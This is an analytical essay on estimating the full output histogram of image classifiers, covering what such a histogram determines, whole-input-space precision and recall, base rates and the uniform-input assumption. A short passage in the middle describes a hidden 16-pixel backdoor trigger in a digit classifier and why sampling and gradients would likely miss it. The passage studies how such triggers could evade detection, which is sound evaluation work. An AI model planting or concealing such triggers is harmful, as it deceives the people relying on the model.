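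The two problems also differ in steepness. The toy entropies span at most 17.3 units. From the peak at −5 to the highest output, about 20, they fall by no more than 0.7 per bin on average, so each bin holds about half as many images as the one before, and a walk can easily step from one to the next. The MNIST histogram could fall by up to 60 units per bin, so the next bin may hold e^60 times fewer images. The toy histogram has no drops that steep, so the match there is no evidence about whether the walk can handle them.

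Before it got stuck on the MNIST network, the plain Wang-Landau program had passed a test on a 16 by 16 Ising model. That model has 2^256 configurations, far more than the number of toy images.

### A test with a known answer at full size

A better test would use the full space of MNIST images and a classifier simple enough for exact counting. A linear classifier meets both conditions. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

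f(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

Trained on MNIST, such a classifier separates 0s from 1s almost perfectly, so it is a realistic model. Round b and the weights to whole numbers, after scaling them up if necessary, and every output is a whole number too. Since each pixel contributes to the sum independently of the others, the histogram can grow one pixel at a time. Let ρᵢ(z) be the number of ways to set the first i pixels so that the running sum is z. Then

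ρᵢ(z) = Σ ρᵢ₋₁(z − wᵢv), summed over the grey levels v from 0 to 255

The calculation starts with ρ₀ = 1 at z = b and 0 everywhere else. It then uses convolution, which also counts how many rolls of several dice give each total.

Two pixels with grey levels of 0, 1 and 2 and weights of 1 and 2 illustrate the method. The first pixel can contribute 0, 1 or 2, in one way each. The second contributes 0, 2 or 4, so we add three copies of the first histogram, shifted by those amounts. The counts for totals from 0 to 6 are then 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to nine, the number of possible images.

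For MNIST images and weights between −10 and 10, the outputs span at most two million values. Keeping a running total avoids adding up 256 terms for each value, so one computer can calculate the histogram with about three billion additions or subtractions of very large integers. The sampler runs on the same rounded classifier, so rounding the weights doesn't weaken the test.

This histogram would provide a test that the toy images can't. If no weight is zero, only one image gives the highest possible output, with every pixel fully black or fully white according to the sign of its weight. The true entropy therefore falls from close to 4,347 at the histogram's peak to 0 at the highest output, and a sampler that overstated this drop by a fifth would clearly fail the test. With a suitable scale for the logits, the curve could also be as steep per bin as the small network's.

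A linear classifier is still easy to explore because each pixel always has the same effect, so the gradient predicts every change exactly and there is nowhere for a sampler to get stuck. A harder test could divide the image into 392 pairs of pixels, apply a separate small nonlinear network to each pair, and add up the outputs. Each pair has only 65,536 possible settings, so a program can list all its outputs, round them, and combine the 392 lists by convolution. This test would include misleading gradients and local optima where a sampler could get stuck, and there would still be an exact answer to compare against. But each pair's contribution is independent of the others, whereas the overlapping filters of a convolutional network link pixels across the image, so a sampler could pass this test and still get stuck on ResNet-18.

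## What the histogram determines and what it leaves open

Suppose that a sampler passed every test in the previous section and returned the exact histogram of a trained network. If Liu and colleagues are right in their abstract, that histogram would capture the network's complete input-output mapping. They never set the argument out in steps, but it seems to run like this:

1. What a network does is its input-output mapping, the full list of inputs with the output for each.
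2. A test set covers only a tiny part of that list.
3. The output distribution counts every input in the input space exactly once.
4. So the output distribution captures the complete mapping.

The first three steps are fine, at least for someone who cares only about behaviour. The fourth doesn't follow, because the histogram counts every input but doesn't record which input produced which output. Similarly, an election result counts every ballot but doesn't show how any particular person voted, unless the vote was unanimous.

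The idea probably comes from physics, where many quantities depend only on a configuration's energy, as Liu and colleagues note. But most questions about a classifier, such as whether it recognises a handwritten 0, concern particular inputs.

### Functions that share a histogram

The table illustrates the problem with three functions of just two bits. "Exclusive or" is 1 when the bits differ.

| Input | First bit | Not the first bit | Exclusive or |
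|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each function outputs 0 twice and 1 twice, so all three have the same histogram. If the right answer is the first bit, their accuracies are 100%, 0% and 50%. A perfect classifier can therefore share its histogram with one that is wrong on every input.

To count the functions that share a histogram, let N be the number of inputs and n₁, n₂, … the counts for each output. Line up the inputs in any of N! orders, give the first n₁ of them the first output, the next n₂ the second output, and so on. Reordering inputs that get the same output changes nothing, so the number of different functions is

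N! / (n₁! n₂! …)

For two bits this is 4! / (2! 2!) = 6. For the 4-pixel counter, with counts of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, it is 50,450,400. There are about 153 billion ways to assign outputs from 0 to 4 to the 16 images, so about one in 3,000 of them has this histogram. A histogram determines the function uniquely only when the function is constant.

Most of those 50 million functions look nothing like a trained network, but even among realistic candidates, the histogram doesn't pick out a single network. Suppose a network's first layer connects every pixel to every hidden unit, and we shuffle which pixel has which set of weights. The new network has the same size and the same weight values in a different order. Its logit for each image is the old network's logit for a scrambled version of that image. Scrambling every possible image in the same way produces the same set of images, so the histogram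 stays exactly the same. But the new network's output for a handwritten 1 is now the old network's output for a scatter of white dots. There are 784!, or about 10^1930, ways to rearrange the pixels of an MNIST image.

### What shuffling can't change

Any two functions with the same histogram differ only in which inputs get which outputs. The exact histogram therefore determines a property if and only if shuffling the outputs among the inputs never changes that property.

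The histogram determines the share of inputs whose output is above a threshold, which is the sum of the shares in the bins above it. It also determines the average output, the spread and any other statistic of the outputs alone. In practice, bin width limits the precision of these values. If the threshold lies inside a bin, the histogram gives only an upper and a lower limit on the share. Placing a bin edge at the threshold avoids this.

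With a cut-off at a logit of 0, the same sum gives the network's bias between classes over all inputs. For MNIST images, this is almost exactly the bias on unstructured inputs, because even the generous set of noisy 1s from the previous section makes up only e^−543 of the input space. This bias may be unrelated to the network's errors on digits. ResNet-18 classifies nearly all unstructured inputs as "0", yet it classifies every test digit correctly.

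The histogram also determines the range of outputs. If the exact count is zero in every bin above some logit, no input produces a higher one, which is the kind of guarantee that verification tools provide. An estimated histogram can show that a bin is occupied, since one sampled image proves it, but not that a bin is empty, because the walk may have missed the images in it.

### How often two models must disagree

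Two different histograms also prove that two models disagree on some minimum share of inputs. Call the models f and g, draw one random input x, and run both on it. For any set T of output values,

P(f(x) in T) − P(g(x) in T) ≤ P(f(x) in T and g(x) not in T) ≤ P(f(x) ≠ g(x))

The first step holds because inputs that both models send into T count towards both probabilities on the left and cancel. The second holds because the outputs must differ if only one of them is in T. The bound is tightest when T contains exactly the outputs that f produces more often than g, which gives

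P(f(x) ≠ g(x)) ≥ ½ Σ |p_f(z) − p_g(z)|, summed over every output z

The right-hand side is the total variation distance. *Stochastic interventions, sensitivity analysis, and optimal transport* (2024) proves the inequality for any two probability distributions on the real numbers and constructs a case where the two sides are equal, so no better bound can come from the histograms alone.

Suppose the 4 pixels form a square, and a second model counts the white pixels in the top row and doubles the result. The white-pixel counter's histogram is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, and the top-row model's is 4, 0, 8, 0, 4. The absolute differences add up to 16, so the models must disagree on at least half that many images, or 8 of the 16, and they disagree on 10.

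When only the predicted class matters, the bound becomes |p − q|, where p and q are the shares of inputs that the two models classify as "1". Levin, in *Coupling*, works through this case with two biased coins and compares it with coins tossed independently, which differ with probability p + q − 2pq. If one model classifies 30% of inputs as "1" and the other 45%, their histograms are consistent with disagreement on 15% of inputs (the minimum), 48% (if their classifications are independent), or 75% (if they never both classify the same input as "1").

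This bound has limited use in practice. The functions "first bit" and "not the first bit" have identical histograms, so the bound is 0, but they disagree on every input. With many bins, the bound can also overstate disagreement. Adding 1 to every logit of the small MNIST network would move nearly all images into the next bin and push the bound close to 100%, but change almost no predicted classes. Common outputs also dominate the sum, so for image classifiers the bound mostly measures disagreement on images that look like static.

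Anyone who has both models can do better by running them on the same inputs. In *Model-diff*, Liu and colleagues do this for language models. They sample texts to which model A gives a negative log-likelihood (NLL) in a chosen range, run model B on the same texts, and make a histogram of the difference

D = NLL_A − NLL_B

The procedure is then repeated with texts sampled from model B. The paper's hypothetical example is a pair of models, one trained on code and one on mathematics. The text "i=i+1" is ordinary code but a false equation, so the code model assigns it a high probability, the mathematics model assigns it a low one, and D is strongly negative. The two models' separate histograms would not show this difference and could even be identical.

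### What shuffling can change

Two functions with the same histogram can have completely different accuracy on real data. ResNet-18 classifies every test image correctly. Suppose we pair each test 0 with an unrecognisable image that has a positive logit, pair each test 1 with one that has a negative logit, and swap the logits within each pair. The resulting function gets every test image wrong but has exactly the same histogram as ResNet-18.

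The histogram also leaves open how close real inputs are to the decision boundary, and so how easily a small change to an image could change the answer. For example, of all possible images with 101 black or white pixels, exactly half have more white pixels than black, and exactly half have an odd number of white pixels, so classifiers for these two properties have the same histogram. Starting from the all-black image, it takes 51 pixel changes to flip the first classifier's answer and one to flip the second's.

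The mechanism inside the network is even further out of reach, because the complete mapping doesn't determine it either. "Exclusive or" has at least two simple networks with two hidden units each:

max(0, a + b) − 2 max(0, a + b − 1)

max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

The first adds the bits and corrects the sum when both are 1, while the second compares them. Their outputs agree on all four inputs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. They found that several different parts of a network could reproduce its behaviour, and that several different algorithms fitted its internal computations. If even the weights and the full mapping are consistent with more than one explanation, a histogram, which contains less information, won't identify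 a single one.

The histogram can miss a hidden trigger. Someone could tamper with an MNIST classifier so that it answers "0" whenever 16 particular pixels have 16 particular grey levels. Only one image in 256^16, or about 3 × 10^38, contains this trigger. The small MNIST network already classifies static as "0", so the affected images would fall into bins that hold vastly more images, and no estimate could detect the change.

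A trigger for "1" could be visible, however, even though it affects an equally small share of the inputs, because visibility depends on how many other images get the same logit. If every image with the trigger gets a logit of 10, about e^4258 images land in that bin. The small network's curve, whose magnitudes may not be reliable, puts the bin's entropy thousands of units below the peak, so an exact plot would show a huge bump at 10.

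A trigger could still go unnoticed. A careful attacker could make it work only on images that already look like digits, which would shrink the bump enormously. The sampler would also have to find the trigger. When a network receives each pixel as 256 switches, one hidden unit can add up the 16 switches that make up the trigger and compute max(0, sum − 15). The unit's output and, under the usual software conventions, its gradient are both 0 until all 16 pixels match, so the gradient can't guide proposals toward the trigger.

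### The reply from representative inputs

The histogram doesn't have to be used alone, because the sampler also returns inputs from each bin, and these provide the information that the counts discard. Liu and colleagues called such samples "side products" when they introduced the algorithm, but much of their follow-up study depends on people looking at the samples and scoring them.

For two-bit inputs, sampling from each bin of the histogram can identify the function. Six functions share the histogram with two 0s and two 1s. Drawing the input 11 from the bin at 1 leaves three of them, and drawing 10 from the same bin leaves only the function that returns the first bit. The same logic applies to a large input space, where the histogram and a complete list of the inputs in each bin would give the full mapping. However, a few hundred images per bin are only a tiny fraction of that list.

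How much can a sample miss? If a share π of a bin's inputs are of some kind, say readable digits, then n independent draws contain none of them with probability (1 − π)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for π gives the largest share that is still compatible with drawing none, at 95% confidence:

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for small drug trials, where doctors might see no side effects in a few patients and wrongly infer that a treatment is harmless. The same formula applies to images drawn from a bin.

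| Draws with no hits | Largest share still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Liu and colleagues scored 30 texts per bin for their language models and consider 40 to 50 annotations per bin enough. That is reasonable for estimating an average score, where 50 draws give a standard error of at most 7 percentage points, but it is weak evidence that a kind of input is absent from the bin. After 50 draws without a readable digit, up to about 6% of the bin could still be readable digits. If the bin holds e^2000 images, 6% of them is about e^1997. So 50 draws reveal only the kinds of input whose entropy is within about 3 units of the bin's total, while the histogram can span thousands of units.

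The limit also applies to only one bin at a time. The follow-up experiments used 150 to 600 bins. If 50 draws from each of 150 bins produced no hits, one could be 95% confident only that the share in every bin was below about 15%.

All of this assumes independent draws that follow the true proportions within the bin. A walk that gets stuck among one kind of image may return 50 images of that kind even if half the bin consists of another kind, and no formula based on n will reveal the error.

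Liu and colleagues accept part of this. They allow that real digits may exist in bins where they drew none, and describe their samples as showing the dominant patterns for each output value. Samples are good for finding such patterns. If the "1" trigger above did fill the bin at 10 and the walk reached it, nearly every image drawn from that bin would have the same 16 pixels, and a person comparing a few dozen images would probably notice. The black backgrounds in the digit experiments were discovered in much the same way. The published abstract of the follow-up study also makes a more modest claim than the original. It describes a way to evaluate models "comprehensively" using an input space, and doesn't mention capturing the complete mapping.

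### Networks with more than two classes

A binary classifier has one logit, but a network that sorts images into ten classes has ten outputs, too many for one histogram. Liu and colleagues therefore take one class at a time and sample the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to it, just as they would sample a logit. This number runs from minus infinity to 0. They tried this on two ResNets, one that reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and one that reached 62% on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. Unlike in the binary experiments, the bins near 0, where correctly classified test photographs lie, were well filled. The CIFAR-10 images they examined from these bins were uninformative to humans.

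Separate histograms of each output lose information about how the outputs combine, which need not happen with a binary classifier. Here are two models with three classes and three inputs. Each cell gives the probabilities for classes 1, 2 and 3 in per cent, with the most probable class in brackets.

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 50, 22, 28 (class 1) | 30, 42, 28 (class 2) |
| x₂ | 40, 42, 18 (class 2) | 40, 22, 38 (class 1) |
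| x₃ | 30, 32, 38 (class 3) | 50, 32, 18 (class 1) |

In both models, across three inputs, class 1 gets probabilities of 50, 40 and 30 percent, class 2 gets 42, 32 and 22 percent, and class 3 gets 38, 28 and 18 percent, so all three histograms match. But model A predicts each class once, while model B predicts class 1 twice and class 3 never. With several classes, separate histograms therefore don't determine the share of inputs in each predicted class, which a binary histogram gives immediately. They do limit that share, because a class with a probability above 1/2 is always predicted and, with ten classes, one below 1/10 never is. Only inputs that give the class a probability between those values are in doubt.

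A joint histogram, which counts inputs for each combination of outputs, removes the doubt, but its number of cells grows exponentially with the number of outputs. Probabilities for ten classes must add up to 1, so only nine can vary freely. With 20 bins for each, there are 20^9, or 512 billion, cells, and for 100 classes there are about 6 × 10^128. Many cells would be empty, but nobody knows in advance which ones, and a flat-histogram walk has to visit all the others repeatedly. Liu and colleagues point to a 2006 extension of the Wang-Landau algorithm that estimates a joint density of states, which is practical for two outputs and perhaps three.

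For many purposes, using the margin as the output avoids the problem. A class's margin is its score minus the highest score among the other classes. It is positive exactly when that class has the highest score, so ten ordinary histograms, one per class, give all ten class shares. They don't show which class came second, and studying confusions between cats and dogs would require a joint histogram of those two scores.

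A joint histogram of all the outputs also stays the same when the inputs are shuffled, so it doesn't reveal accuracy either. Measuring accuracy requires a second coordinate from outside the model, the right answer for each input. Counting pairs of output and right answer separates the three two-bit functions. "First bit" has only matching pairs, "not the first bit" has only mismatched ones, and "exclusive or" has two of each. For images and texts, the right answer usually has to come from a person, who can label a few thousand inputs but not 10^1888.

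## Precision and recall over the whole input space

Measuring a model's accuracy requires correct answers from people, who can supply only a few thousand. In December 2023, Liu and colleagues proposed OmniInput, a method that uses the output distribution to extend those judgements to the whole input space. It produces a precision-recall curve, a standard summary of how well a model picks out one class.

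Precision is the share of the inputs accepted by a model that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the inputs in the class that the model accepts. If a test set contains 100 handwritten 1s and a model accepts 60 images, of which 54 are 1s, its precision is 90% and its recall is 54%. Lowering the cut-off for acceptance makes the model accept more images, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every cut-off.

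### From scored samples to a curve

The method has four steps.

1. Run a sampler on the model to estimate ρ(z), and keep some of the inputs it draws from each bin.
2. Show these inputs to people who have studied the training set. They give each input a score from 0 (nothing like the target class) to 1 (clearly a member).
3. Average the scores in each bin. The result is the precision per bin, r(z).
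4. For each threshold λ, combine the bins into one precision and one recall, and plot the pair.

For a digit classifier whose target class is "1", the model accepts every image with a logit of λ or more. A bin with ρ(z) images and an average score of r(z) contributes r(z)ρ(z) good images, so

precision = Σ r(z)ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z)

recall = Σ r(z)ρ(z) / (number of 1s in the whole input space)

where every sum runs over the bins with z ≥ λ. For a language model, where low values of z mean that the model finds a text likely, the sums run over z ≤ λ instead.

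Nobody knows the number of 1s in the whole input space. In principle, it is the sum of r(z)ρ(z) over all bins, including those where the model predicts "0". But the peak bin holds most of the 10^1888 possible images, and even if 50 images drawn from a bin include no digits, up to 6% of the bin could still be digits. Six percent of the peak bin would outnumber all the good images that the model accepts, so the sum does not give a useful estimate.

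However, the unknown total is the same for every model as long as the same people do the scoring, so Liu and colleagues leave it out and report recall up to a constant factor. If one model accepts a thousand times as many good images as another, its recall is a thousand times higher. A lower bound on the total also gives an upper bound on recall. The section on digit classifiers counts at least e^3804 noisy but readable 1s, so a model that accepts e^3000 good images has a recall of at most e^−804.

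### Three bins

The sums give odd results when counts differ by large factors. For example, a model might have three bins above its threshold, each holding ten billion times as many inputs as the next one up. The entropy then differs by 23 units between adjacent bins, which is small compared with the differences in the MNIST histograms.

| Logit | Inputs, ρ | Average score, r | Good inputs, rρ | Precision with the threshold here |
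|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10^10 | 0.9 | 9 × 10^9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10^20 | 0.6 | 6 × 10^19 | 0.60000000003 |
| 5 | 10^30 | 0.02 | 2 × 10^28 | 0.02000000006 |

With the threshold at 5, the model accepts all three bins, and the excellent images at 15 have almost no effect on its precision. For steep histograms, Liu and colleagues approximate precision as r(z*), where z* is the most populous bin that the model accepts. They similarly approximate recall as proportional to the largest value of r(z)ρ(z).

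Precision therefore hardly depends on the magnitudes of ρ. Only the order of the bins by ρ matters, so a sampler that overstated every entropy difference by 20% would give the same precision. The same error would change the ratio of the recalls at 15 and 5 by a factor of about 10,000.

This also means that recall needs a logarithmic axis. If every good input lay in these three bins, recall would be 4.5 × 10^−19 at a threshold of 15, 3 × 10^−9 at 10, and 1 at 5. On a linear axis, the first two values would be indistinguishable from zero.

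The recall estimate is also unreliable where r is small. Suppose that 50 draws from the bin at 5 include no good input, which would happen about a third of the time if the true share were 2%. The estimated number of good inputs at that threshold would then be 6 × 10^19 instead of 2 × 10^28. Estimated precision would fall from 2% to almost zero, a small absolute error, but estimated recall would be too low by a factor of about 300 million.

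The same collapse happens inside each bin. Where the histogram is steep, r(z) describes only the images at the bin's more populous edge.

The same sums also give the false-positive rate, the share of inputs outside the class that the model accepts. Liu and colleagues show that it is proportional to Σ (1 − r(z))ρ(z). The constant is easy to find here because almost no image is a digit, so the number of negatives is practically the size of the whole input space. If the three bins belonged to an MNIST classifier, its false-positive rate at a threshold of 5 would be about 10^−1858, even though 98% of the images it accepted would be false positives. Nearly any model that rejects static will have a false-positive rate close to zero over the whole input space, so a low rate is not good evidence that the images a model accepts are correct.

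### Comparing models that choose their own tests

In this method, each model supplies its own test images, so two models are scored on different sets. Liu and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair. In their example, two models search the internet for fluent sentences. One returns repeated words, and the other returns three fluent sentences and two noisy ones. Since both models had the same task and searched the same internet, the difference in results comes from the models.

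Recall also requires the two models' counts to share a scale. A histogram that includes the peak already has an absolute scale. If the sampler covers only part of the output range, Liu and colleagues use the inputs that both models place in that range as a common reference. Suppose model A places 500 inputs in the range and model B places 200, with 100 in common. Of 50 samples from A, about 10 will be shared inputs, and of 50 from B, about 25. A therefore has 50/10 = 5 times as many inputs in the range as the overlap, and B has 50/25 = 2 times as many. The ratio of 5 to 2 matches the true ratio of 500 to 200.

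This works only when the overlap is a sizeable share of both ranges. If each range holds e^1100 inputs, two models could have e^1000 inputs in common and sampling might still never find one.

A simple cross-check would run each model on the good images found for the other. If model B rejected most of A's readable 1s, that would be direct evidence, without a histogram, that B has low recall on that kind of 1. Liu and colleagues leave cross-checking to future work, because an input that is typical for one model may be a rare exception for another and the counts would need aligning.

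### Five test sets and one input space

Before applying the method to digit classifiers, Liu and colleagues evaluated the classifiers on five test sets. They scored each model by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a model that ranks every image of a 1 above all other images. The order of the models changed from one test set to another, and the researchers took this as a reason to stop relying on predefined test sets.

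The scores differ far more between test sets than between models. The models scored between 79% and 100% on images from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits, but only between 14% and 16% on QMNIST. Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed MNIST to make QMNIST in *Cold Case*, tracing the digits back to their original scans and recovering 50,000 test images that had been lost since the 1990s. Since QMNIST contains the same kind of digits as MNIST, it would be strange for good digit classifiers to fail on it.

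The likely explanation is a labelling problem. QMNIST's test set has 60,000 images of all ten digits. If the 1s from the 10,000 MNIST test images were the positives and this whole set was the negatives, about six 1s would be labelled negative for each 1 labelled positive. No model could tell them apart, since the first 10,000 QMNIST images are near-exact copies of the MNIST test images. A perfect detector of 1s would then have a precision of about 1/7, or 14%, which is what the models scored. If the images were labelled this way, the ranking of the models on QMNIST is noise.

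EMNIST fits this explanation less well. The split used in the comparison has 62 classes, and almost half of its images are digits (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, 2017, *EMNIST*). Either someone removed the 1s, or the models could distinguish them from MNIST's. The second is possible because Cohen and colleagues enlarged each character to fill as much of the frame as possible, while MNIST fits its digits into a smaller box. In either case, the gap between 79% and 100% is a real difference between models.

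Yadav and Bottou also offer evidence that test-set rankings can be stable when the new images are of the same kind as the old ones. They trained standard classifiers and compared their errors on the usual MNIST test images and the recovered ones. A small convolutional network's error rose from 0.82% to 1.08%, and others also tended to do slightly worse, but the order of the classifiers stayed broadly the same. This doesn't show that rankings would survive a change in the kind of negative image, and testing over the whole input space is an extreme change of that sort.

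Over the whole input space, the models differed much more clearly. The small convolutional network from the follow-up study had almost no precision, because its high-logit samples contained no digits. The ResNet that had learned to generate images of 1s had good precision but low recall. The images it accepted did look like 1s, but it accepted relatively few. The best model overall was a ResNet trained with noise augmentation, which adds artificial noise to training images.

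Precision was worse on photographs, almost zero over the input space for a ResNet that separates airplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, even though it classified 93.34% of test photographs correctly. Its histogram hadn't converged, so any estimate of recall is unusable. The precision estimate is more reliable because it depends mainly on what the sampled images look like, but if the sampling walk got stuck, it could have missed a more common kind of image.

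The experiments cover only a handful of networks, each with its own design and training, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the noise. Liu and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and don't present it as a conclusive study of architectures or training methods. They published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, which covers both vision and language models.

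### The people who do the scoring

The abstract of the published version describes the annotation effort as modest. Scoring 50 images in each of the 150 to 600 bins used in the experiments would require 7,500 to 30,000 scores per model, or about 10 to 42 hours at five seconds per image. The collapse of precision to a single bin suggests that annotators could do less work by thoroughly scoring only a few bins at the thresholds of interest.

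Each model produces its own images, so the scoring has to be repeated for every model. A conventional test set needs labelling only once, and any number of models can then use it.

People also disagree about what counts as a 1. Liu and colleagues found that the amount of disagreement varied between models. In their measurement on text, two people scored the same samples from a language model, and r(z) ranged from 0.19 to 0.26 across six bins, with errors of 0.01 to 0.05. An error of 0.05 on a value of 0.19 is substantial for precision, but for recall it shifts the logarithm by about a quarter of a unit, which is negligible compared with the uncertainty in ρ. Two people are too few to show how far a strict annotator and a lenient one could differ.

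To avoid the labour, one could let a machine do the scoring. Liu and colleagues tried the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common measure for image generators. It feeds two sets of images, here the samples and real digits, to a network called Inception that was trained on photographs. It then summarises each set's internal features by their mean m and covariance C, and computes

FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^(1/2))

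A lower value means that the two sets have more similar Inception features. The measure proved a poor substitute for human scores, which isn't surprising, since Inception learned its features from photographs, not digits or static. The measure also describes a set of images rather than a single image. A typical version uses 2,048 features, whose covariance matrix has about two million distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from fifty images per bin.

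A better machine judge may now exist. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein et al., 2025) tested people and vision models on distorted photographs and found that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. A strong model might therefore score noisy images more consistently than a tired person does. The finding also means that a human score of 0 may be wrong, because a model could correctly detect a digit that the annotator can't see, and the method would count this as the model's error. However, a machine judge would have to score images unlike any it was trained on, and such images can fool even strong classifiers.

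### How rare digits are

There is a more basic objection to these precision figures, which has to do with base rates. Let π be the share of all inputs that belong to the class, T the share of those that the model accepts (its recall), and F the false-positive rate. Bayes' formula gives

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

When a post office sorts envelopes on which 0s and 1s are equally common, π is 1/2, and a classifier with T = 99% and F = 1% has a precision of 99%. When π is tiny, precision reaches 50% only if (1 − π)F is at most πT. Even a model that accepts every 1 therefore needs F below roughly π, and for a precision of 90% it needs F below roughly π/9.

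For one handwritten shape, the noisy 1s from the section on digit classifiers make up e^−543 of the input space, or about 10^−236. High precision therefore requires a classifier to accept fewer than about one in 10^236 of the images that aren't 1s. Ordinary tests can't establish a rate this low. If a classifier makes no false positives on 60,000 images, we can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate F is below 0.005% on images of that kind. Even e^61 random images, far more than anyone could test, would only establish a limit of around e^−60. Ordinary use doesn't test it either, because no classifier will ever be given 10^236 images.

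The small convolutional network may therefore have failed a test that is irrelevant to its task, since a network can have zero precision over the whole input space and still have 98% precision on the mail.

The generative ResNet and the noise-augmented ResNet both reached good precision, so the test can distinguish between models, despite the objection. They could do this because F over the whole input space has little to do with F on a test set. Nearly all negatives are static, and a network can easily give all ordinary static a very low logit. The difficulty is ensuring that the rare images with high logits are mostly 1s rather than junk.

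Bayes' formula also contains T, which the simple version of the objection sets to 1. If the small network in the first study had a curve even roughly as steep as reported, its F was below e^−2000, far smaller than π. For precision to be low, T would also have to be tiny. The network would then reject almost all noisy 1s and mostly accept a different minuscule set of images that only have something in common with 1s. That would be a fault in what the network learned, not just a side effect of the base rate.

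High precision is less impressive if the annotators are generous. The count of noisy 1s allowed 128 dark grey levels for each background pixel and 128 light ones for each stroke pixel. With k levels per pixel, the count would be k^784.

| Grey levels allowed, k | Appearance | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| 201 | a faint 1 in heavy noise | e^−190 |
| 128 | noisy but readable | e^−543 |
| 26 | nearly clean | e^−1793 |

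Other shapes and positions make little difference, since even a billion of them add at most 21 to the exponent. But π is e^353 times larger for an annotator who accepts the faint 1s than for one who accepts only the readable ones, and the false-positive rate that the model must stay below is higher by the same factor.

Nearly all images that meet the annotator's standard only just meet it, whichever standard is used, so recall over the whole input space mostly measures how much noise a model tolerates. If the generative ResNet accepts only nearly clean 1s, its recall among readable 1s is around e^−1250, even if it recognizes every real handwritten 1. This probably explains its low recall, and training with noise would help a model on this measure.

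A strict annotator could reverse the ranking. Suppose the noise-augmented ResNet's high-logit bins contain mostly readable but very noisy images of the digit 1. An annotator who gives these a score of 1 would find excellent precision, while one who requires images to pass for scanned digits would find none. Scores between 0 and 1 are ambiguous, because an average of 0.3 could mean that three images in ten are perfect or that all ten are barely legible. Publishing the sampled images along with the curve lets readers apply their own standard, which they probably should do for such noisy inputs.

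### Perfect classifiers and perfect generators

A model with perfect precision and recall over the input space would accept every image of a 1 and nothing else, so sampling at random from the images it accepts would produce only 1s. Liu and colleagues therefore speculate that a perfect classifier and a perfect generator would be the same model.

There is something to this. An ordinary classifier that learns from equal numbers of 0s and 1s aims for the logit

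z = ln (p(x | 1) / p(x | 0))

where p(x | 1) is the probability that the process behind the training data produces image x when it produces a 1. Only the ratio counts, and without static in the training data, nothing fixes the ratio there. Liu and colleagues make a similar point when they write that classifiers for open use must also learn how probable the inputs themselves are.

Now replace the 0s with uniformly random images, each of which has probability 1/|Ω|. The ideal logit becomes

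z = ln p(x | 1) + ln |Ω|

The second term is a constant, 4,347 for MNIST, so the classifier's logit is the log-probability of the image plus a constant, which is what a generative model needs to learn. The speculation is therefore true of an ideal classifier trained on this task.

Real training would fall well short of the ideal. Checking whether an image is mostly black separates digits from static almost perfectly, so once a network has learned this rule, learning what a 1 looks like would barely reduce its loss. Teaching it that would require harder negatives, such as half-formed digits, which random draws almost never produce.

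The speculation is weaker for classifiers in general, because a classifier can label every image correctly without representing how often each one occurs. Suppose there are only three possible images and two of them are 1s, one common in real handwriting (90% of 1s) and one rare (10%). A classifier with logits of 10, 10 and −10 is perfect, but sampling from the images it accepts gives the two 1s equally often, so it isn't a perfect generator of handwriting. The mismatch would be far larger in the space of MNIST images, where uniform samples from all acceptable 1s would almost always be among the noisiest that anyone accepts.

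Turning a classifier into a generator also requires a way to find the images it accepts. *Inverting Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that doesn't rely on random search. The method starts from the desired class probabilities and works backwards through the layers, undoing each activation function and applying an approximate inverse of each weight matrix. At every layer it adds a random vector from the null space, the set of changes to the layer's input that leave its output the same. Finally, it runs the network forwards to check the result. The null space of a first layer with 784 inputs and 100 units has at least 684 dimensions. Pixel changes within this space don't affect the logit, so a network of this shape must accept many very different images.

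For some perfect classifiers, there is probably no efficient way to find the inputs they accept. With the right threshold, the network built from a 3-SAT formula in the section on enumeration recognises the formula's solutions without error. Checking a candidate takes only one forward pass, but finding a solution means solving the formula, which is NP-hard in general, even when every weight is known.

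## Which inputs should count, and how this changes for language models

The small convolutional network's near-zero precision over the whole input space matters only to someone who accepts the uniform input distribution.

### The case for equal weights

Liu and colleagues argue that nobody knows in advance what inputs a model in open use will receive, so all inputs should count equally. Any other weighting would reflect the preferences of whoever chose it, as a test set does. They also distrust test inputs from a second model, because that model has its own unknown biases.

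Weighting every possible input equally leaves none out. Liu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that encounters a backdoor pattern, which may look like noise to a person but make the car misread a stop sign. A test set of street photographs wouldn't contain the pattern.

This is a good argument for including every input, but a weak one for weighting them equally. An attacker chooses the pattern on purpose, so its share of the input space doesn't affect how often it turns up. It matters only whether such an input exists, and any distribution that gives every input a nonzero probability is enough to show this, because a bin that is empty under one such distribution is empty under all of them.

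The assumption has better support in physics, where predictions based on it agree with measurements. Physicists also have a reason to spread the probability evenly over the positions and momenta of particles rather than over other variables, because by Liouville's theorem the laws of motion keep that distribution uniform. There is no comparable reason to spread it evenly over the values of a particular grey scale or the tokens of a particular vocabulary.

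### How the encoding changes the histogram

The underlying rule, which philosophers call the principle of indifference, is to give possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule can give conflicting answers when there is more than one way to describe the possibilities. In Bas van Fraassen's example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we know nothing else about them. The probability that a cube has a side of at most half a foot is 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over side lengths, 1/4 if over face areas, and 1/8 if over volumes.

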